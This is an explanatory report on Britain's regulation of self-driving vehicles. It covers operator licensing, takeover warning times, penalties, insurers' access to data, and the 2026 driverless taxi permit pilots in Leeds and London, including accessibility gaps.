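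The number of vans one assistant may support is also undecided. Suppose each van needs three minutes of help every two hours. Twenty vans would then take up half an assistant's time, but if the burst main stopped six of them at once, the last would wait 15 minutes, perhaps in front of a fire engine. A limit on waiting times might therefore protect the public better than a fixed ratio of vans to assistants. techUK opposes fixed external requirements and would leave staffing to each company's safety case.

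It would also let operators contract out work freely, since they keep the legal duty. The Department expects some to contract out remote operations. UN cybersecurity rules cover only the vehicle, so the licence will have to cover security at the operations centre, whoever runs it.

This broadly follows recommendations 50 to 60, in which the Commissions proposed a licensed operator for every such vehicle, with checks on repute, finances and competence. They also proposed that operators submit a safety case and have an establishment in Great Britain. The Department did not ask about either of these requirements, or about whether remote workers could be based abroad.

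### Ten seconds to take over

The older UN regulation on lane-keeping gives a person at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand, and this has become the usual international benchmark. The Act sets no figure, and neither did the draft of the new UN regulation, which left manufacturers to justify their own timing. techUK wants Britain to take the same approach as the draft.

DAC Beachcroft thinks ten seconds is very likely too short, and wants longer periods for inexperienced users and for heavy vehicles. It cites a 2013 study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers' steering stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds after they took back control. The study measured how well people drove after a handover, so it suggests that someone can respond in time and still drive badly, but it does not show that drivers need 40 seconds' notice.

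A longer warning is also not always possible. At 70 mph a car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds and 1.25 kilometres in 40, which is usually beyond the range of its sensors. A long warning would work for a planned motorway exit, but the car must be able to handle an unexpected obstacle by itself.

DAC Beachcroft would block the feature until each driver has completed a training course shown on the car's screen, while techUK opposes compulsory training, which it sees as a barrier to the market.

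### Penalties and investigations

The Vehicle Certification Agency and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency will probably share in-use regulation. They would start with advice and warnings, then move to the formal sanctions in the Act. The Department is considering setting the maximum fine as a fixed sum, a percentage of turnover, or the higher of the two. Its examples range from £2 million under telecommunications law to 10% of turnover under gas law. A fixed cap of £25 million would be only 0.025% of annual turnover for a company that turns over £100 billion, so a percentage would deter the largest firms much better.

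Finding infractions may be harder than punishing them. techUK argued that a system able to detect its own infraction would not have committed it, so regulators should rely on the police, traffic authorities and the public. That is a fair point when a car misreads a speed-limit sign, but the company could later compare the car's records with official speed limits, once authorities supply them digitally.

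The Act's no-blame inspectors will be able to investigate near misses as well as collisions, and will publish non-binding safety recommendations. The Department plans to model them on the air, rail and marine accident investigation branches, and to prevent the in-use regulator from obtaining their evidence. This would bring the scheme closer to the independent unit the Commissions wanted, although the Secretary of State will still appoint the inspectors.

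### What insurers can see

After a crash, an insurer needs to know whether the car was driving itself. An injured person in the driving seat can claim compensation if the car was driving itself and caused the crash, but an ordinary policy would not cover their injuries if they were driving and caused it.

Recommendation 73 proposes storing data for 39 months, which would cover the three years in which a victim can bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. The Department is considering this period, and notes that simple timestamps take up little space. The draft UN guidelines set no minimum period. Car parts suppliers object to storing too much, and CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns of higher cloud costs and compliance bottlenecks. The Department's list of likely timestamps omits transition demands,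 which the Commissions included, though the list may be incomplete.

techUK wants data sharing with insurers to stay voluntary. DAC Beachcroft, like the Association of British Insurers, wants it to be mandatory. The insurers have the better case on crash data: they must pay the victim first and may then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer, so a voluntary system would leave the evidence with their likely opponent. Their interest in using vehicle data to set prices is harder to justify, given the privacy costs.

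Recovering that money depends partly on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is poorly suited to software. The Law Commissions recommended a review of product liability law (Recommendation 71), and the Law Commission included one in its 2025 programme of law reform. The call for evidence does not mention it.

### Marketing and the timetable

The government has made slightly more progress on the marketing rules. In June 2025 it proposed reserving terms including "self-driving", "driverless" and "automated vehicle" for authorised vehicles, according to *Automated Vehicles – Launch of the first consultation papers*, a summary by the law firm Weightmans. A company that avoids those terms could still commit an offence if its advertising is likely to make users think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

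Lord Hendy, a transport minister, said in March 2026 that the evidence would inform another consultation, on proposed regulations (Parallel Parliament, *Motor Insurance*, 2026). In *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, Slaughter and May expected further consultations during 2026 on subjects including data retention and in-use enforcement.

The official target is still the second half of 2027, but the schedule is tight. The Department took nine and a half months to turn its evidence on the safety standard into a draft. At the same pace, proposals for authorisation and licensing would appear in late December 2026. A three-month consultation would then leave about nine months to settle the regulations, get them through Parliament and prepare the agencies to use them. Companies would also need time to apply, so the scheme could start on schedule before any authorised vehicles are on the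 road.

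## Self-driving taxi permits and pilots in 2026

Since 15 May 2026, the government has been able to permit driverless taxis before the full scheme is in force. Its automated passenger services permits let companies carry passengers in pilot vehicles with no driver. The permits come from recommendations 61 to 64 of the joint report, but ministers introduced them before most of the protections that the Law Commissions expected to accompany them.

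### Why the Commissions wanted permits

British taxi and bus law assumes that every vehicle has a driver. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought that driverless services might therefore be illegal in some forms and unregulated in others. A car with no driver may not count as a private hire vehicle (a minicab, which passengers must book in advance), so a determined company might run a fleet without a licence, while a more cautious one might stay away because it could not satisfy rules that assume a driver. England and Wales also had 316 licensing authorities, and one with low standards could license cars that then worked in other areas.

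The Commissions thought it too early to design permanent rules, because nobody knew how passengers would manage without a driver. Some older people rely on the driver to help them from their front door to the car. Adults with mobility difficulties in England made an average of 21 taxi or private hire trips in 2019, against 11 for the general population, so they had a lot at stake in the price and design of self-driving services. Many consultees doubted that cameras could replace a human presence when strangers share a car. Empty cars might also circle the streets between fares. The Commissions favoured charging them by the mile, but made no recommendation because the government had no general plan for replacing fuel duty.

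They proposed a temporary arrangement that would produce evidence:

- Recommendation 61: ministers in London, Edinburgh and Cardiff should be able to grant interim permits in place of taxi, private hire and bus licences. A taxi-like service would need the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it ran.
- Recommendation 62: a licensed operator should carry passengers in driverless vehicles only under a permit.
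- Recommendation 63: a statutory accessibility panel should assess each application and help to develop national standards.
- Recommendation 64: in the longer term, the Secretary of State should set those standards for all driverless passenger services.

Part 5 of the Act follows recommendation 61 fairly closely, but the permits are no longer interim. The government expects to make them compulsory for driverless passenger services once operator licensing begins, which would carry out recommendation 62. The Commissions had suggested that permits last at most three years, with no automatic right of renewal. Ministers chose a five-year maximum to match private hire operators' licences.

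The Commissions expected a company to obtain local consent before applying to the minister. Under section 85 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government instead asks the licensing authority for consent, and no reply within six weeks counts as consent.

### A year earlier than planned

On 10 June 2025 ministers announced that they would bring the permits forward. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, a statement to Parliament, Transport Secretary Alexander (2025) said that pilots with paying passengers and no safety driver would begin from spring 2026. Ministers wanted economic growth, early investment and lessons for the full scheme.

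Ministers consulted on draft regulations from 21 July to 28 September 2025 and received 169 responses, half of them from individuals. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), they made one change afterwards, which lets officials share more information with emergency services.

Ministers kept the proposal to charge applicants no fee during the pilots, although more respondents opposed it than supported it (46% to 40%). Of the 17 local authorities that answered, 12 were against, mostly because they would need money to handle consent decisions. Ministers said they did not yet know what the scheme would cost to run.

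The other objection was about appeals. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides applications on the Secretary of State's behalf, and a company that disagrees can only ask the DVSA to review its decision. One technology developer pointed out that the Law Commissions had recommended appeals to a tribunal. The Department called internal review proportionate for early deployments. Internal review may be tolerable for a handful of pilots, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement because a refusal could close down a business.

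Lightwood (2026) announced in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the government was laying the regulations before Parliament on 23 April. They took effect on 15 May under a procedure that requires no vote. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee drew them to the House's special attention in its *2nd Report* (2026), published on 22 May, a week after they took effect.

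### Twenty taxis in Leeds

The Department for Transport expects companies to hold substantial discussions with officials before they apply to run driverless taxis, according to its guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). The cars also need ordinary approval and registration. Officials don't expect vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls to be approved under current rules, so the taxis will probably still have steering wheels.

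The company first needs a vehicle special order, because a driverless taxi is likely to break some standard rules, such as the restriction on leaving a vehicle unattended. The order also sets safety conditions. To get it, the company must show that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Vehicle Certification Agency audits the company's processes, reviews its safety case and runs spot tests on roads, tracks and simulators. Officials also inspect the company's operations. The company's remote staff may send guidance to the cars but may not drive them.

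If the taxis pass, the Secretary of State can list them under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as capable of safely driving themselves. The Act's insurance rule then applies to them.

The company can apply to the DVSA for its permit at the same time. It must show good repute and adequate finances, and explain how it will handle complaints, breakdowns and passengers who feel unsafe. Its plans might include cameras and a panic button, and should cover how someone with limited mobility would get out in an emergency.

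The DVSA then asks Leeds City Council, which licenses the city's taxis, for consent. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), largely leaves councils to choose the grounds for their decision. The council could object to the effect on traffic or to where the taxis would wait between trips, but it does not have to judge whether they drive safely.

The council can only consent or refuse. If it would accept ten taxis but not 20, it has to negotiate before the formal request arrives. A refusal counts as consent unless the council gives written reasons. If it does, the application ends, and the Act provides no specific right of appeal against the refusal.

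The DVSA must also consult any emergency services and traffic authorities that the taxis would substantially affect. These bodies have no veto, but the DVSA may refuse the permit or add conditions to meet their concerns.

During the pilot period, permits will last no more than 12 to 18 months. Holders should apply to renew between six and two months before expiry, so a company with a 12-month permit may have only half a year's evidence to offer if it applies as early as it can. If the DVSA takes too long to decide, the old permit continues, up to the five-year limit.

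If the company later wants 50 taxis, it needs the council's consent again, but the council can't suspend the permit, even in an emergency. One local authority objected to this during the consultation. The DVSA can suspend a permit immediately in urgent cases and hear the company's side afterwards.

Scottish and Welsh ministers decide on permits for taxi-like services in their own countries. A bus-like service needs local consent only where a public body controls the bus network through franchising, which in March 2026 meant London and Greater Manchester.

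### What the pilots lack

Much of the Act will not apply until late 2027, so the pilots rely on substitutes:

| Full scheme | During the pilots |
|---|---|
| Authorisation of each self-driving feature | A vehicle special order and listing under the 2018 Act |
| A statement of safety principles that Parliament has approved | A similar safety level in non-statutory guidance |
| An authorised self-driving entity | Duties on the companies that hold the order and permit |
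| A licensed operator | Checks on the operator before officials issue the order |
| Fines on companies for traffic infractions | Ordinary police and council enforcement, and power to suspend or withdraw permits |

The first four substitutes cover much of what the permanent rules cover, but they rely heavily on guidance, which ministers can change without Parliament's approval.

The fifth is weaker. If a Leeds taxi stops where it shouldn't, the council can send a penalty charge to the registered keeper, but if it runs a red light, there may be nobody to prosecute because the car has no driver. The Law Commissions did not think a court would treat the operator as the driver, and warned that relying on criminal law alone would leave gaps.

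The DVSA can suspend or withdraw a permit after a serious or repeated infraction. This is a strong deterrent but a poor way to deal with ordinary mistakes, a point one consultation respondent made about cars that enter a yellow box junction before the exit is clear. The Department will nevertheless not impose monetary penalties until the Act is fully implemented. Until then, the company must report its infractions, and must report collisions within 24 hours.

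The pilots also depart from the Commissions' advice on safety drivers. The Commissions would have allowed passenger trials in vehicles not yet authorised, but only with a safety driver on board. Ministers have made driverless passenger services possible more than a year before any vehicle can be authorised. Small fleets and short permits limit the risk, but passengers and other road users will not have the protection of the full legal scheme during the pilots.

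### Uber and Wayve put a driver in the car

On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving software company, began carrying paying passengers in London. The cars had private hire licences from Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the capital's taxis and minicabs, rather than the new permits (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*).

Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that this route requires a licensed driver in the driving seat who is ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. If a Wayve car speeds, its driver has committed the offence, even if the software set the speed. This fits the Commissions' distinction between assisted driving and self-driving, but the driver still has the problem of staying alert while the software drives.

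The companies could have sought a permit while keeping their drivers, because Part 5 also covers trials of vehicles still in development. The older route let them start without a permit, though on a small scale. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 Wayve cars on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers in London.

### Why London had no driverless permits

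The day after the launch, Popa reported that no company in London had completed the first stage of the permit process. The Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) quotes Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, as saying that the approval process "is still playing out", with no clear end date.

Anonymous sources had told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame because it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed. Kersley interviewed TfL insiders, companies and researchers, and found that the causes were more complicated and included disputes inside TfL, technical problems and a political struggle at City Hall. TfL has said it will publish guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but by October it had given no date.

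A company can legally apply for a permit even though TfL has not published guidance. If the DVSA requests consent, TfL has six weeks to answer, like any other authority. But a refusal ends the application, so a company has good reason to wait until it knows what TfL wants.

The government's timetable probably mattered too. The government had promised driverless services from spring 2026, but the permit regulations did not take effect until mid-May. Uber and Wayve launched 16 weeks later. In that time, a company seeking a driverless permit would have had to finish a safety assessment that no British agency had done before, and then obtain TfL's consent. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, a legal briefing from June, noted that the guidance gave no fixed opening date for applications.

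Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu were also preparing commercial services in London in September. The Department cited Waymo's US crash record in its work on the safety standard. Kersley did not expect any driverless taxis in London before the end of the year.

### The London Assembly wants more control

In October, the Transport Committee of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the Mayor, published an investigation of these plans. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) finds considerable uncertainty about many of the claimed benefits. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims. The committee also heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and about poor interactions with emergency services.

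It was not convinced by plans to protect passengers during an assault, coercion or a medical emergency. The Department requires permit applicants to have a safeguarding policy and to give passengers a way to contact remote support. A remote worker can talk to a passenger and call the police, but can't turn round and respond in person as a driver can.

Private hire drivers told the committee they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. The committee wants TfL to seek funding and a fair transition for them. The government forecasts that self-driving vehicles will create up to 38,000 jobs by 2035. That is fewer than the number of drivers on Uber's London app alone, and there is little reason to think drivers who lose work would get the new jobs.

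The committee's main demand is that the government give TfL the power to grant permits. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, found the committee's case persuasive. This would go further than the Law Commissions' proposal, under which ministers would grant permits and local authorities would have a veto. The Commissions worried that a weak authority would license cars for use elsewhere, which is not much of an argument against letting TfL decide who operates in London.

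TfL can already block a service, so granting the permits would mainly let it set terms. At present the DVSA decides whether a permit should cap the number of cars, while TfL can refuse the whole application or a later request to add more cars. If TfL granted the permits, it could approve 50 cars when a company asked for 500, and could itself suspend the service if the cars blocked buses.

The London Assembly has since considered uses beyond taxis. Its *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026), published on 3 December, called on the Mayor and TfL to study how public transport could lead the use of self-driving vehicles.

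### An accessibility panel without legal powers

The cars on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible, and the Transport Committee noted that companies plan to remove the driver who might have helped older and disabled passengers board safely. The Law Commissions designed recommendation 63 to catch this kind of problem early. Their proposed panel could have vetoed any permit, and one of its tests would have been whether disabled people had helped design the service.

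The government has created a panel, which Lightwood described in April as a "new non-statutory body" that would advise on accessibility and help to develop guidance. The Department planned the panel's first meetings for spring 2026. The panel's published role is to make recommendations to the government about accessible services in general, and the application process gives it no vote on individual permits.

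Recommendation 64 has made less progress. Part 5 does not require the Secretary of State to set national accessibility standards, and the pilot guidance instead calls for an accessibility plan from each company. The DVSA could refuse a permit to a company with a poor plan, but Part 5 does not stop it from granting one for a fleet that no wheelchair user can board.
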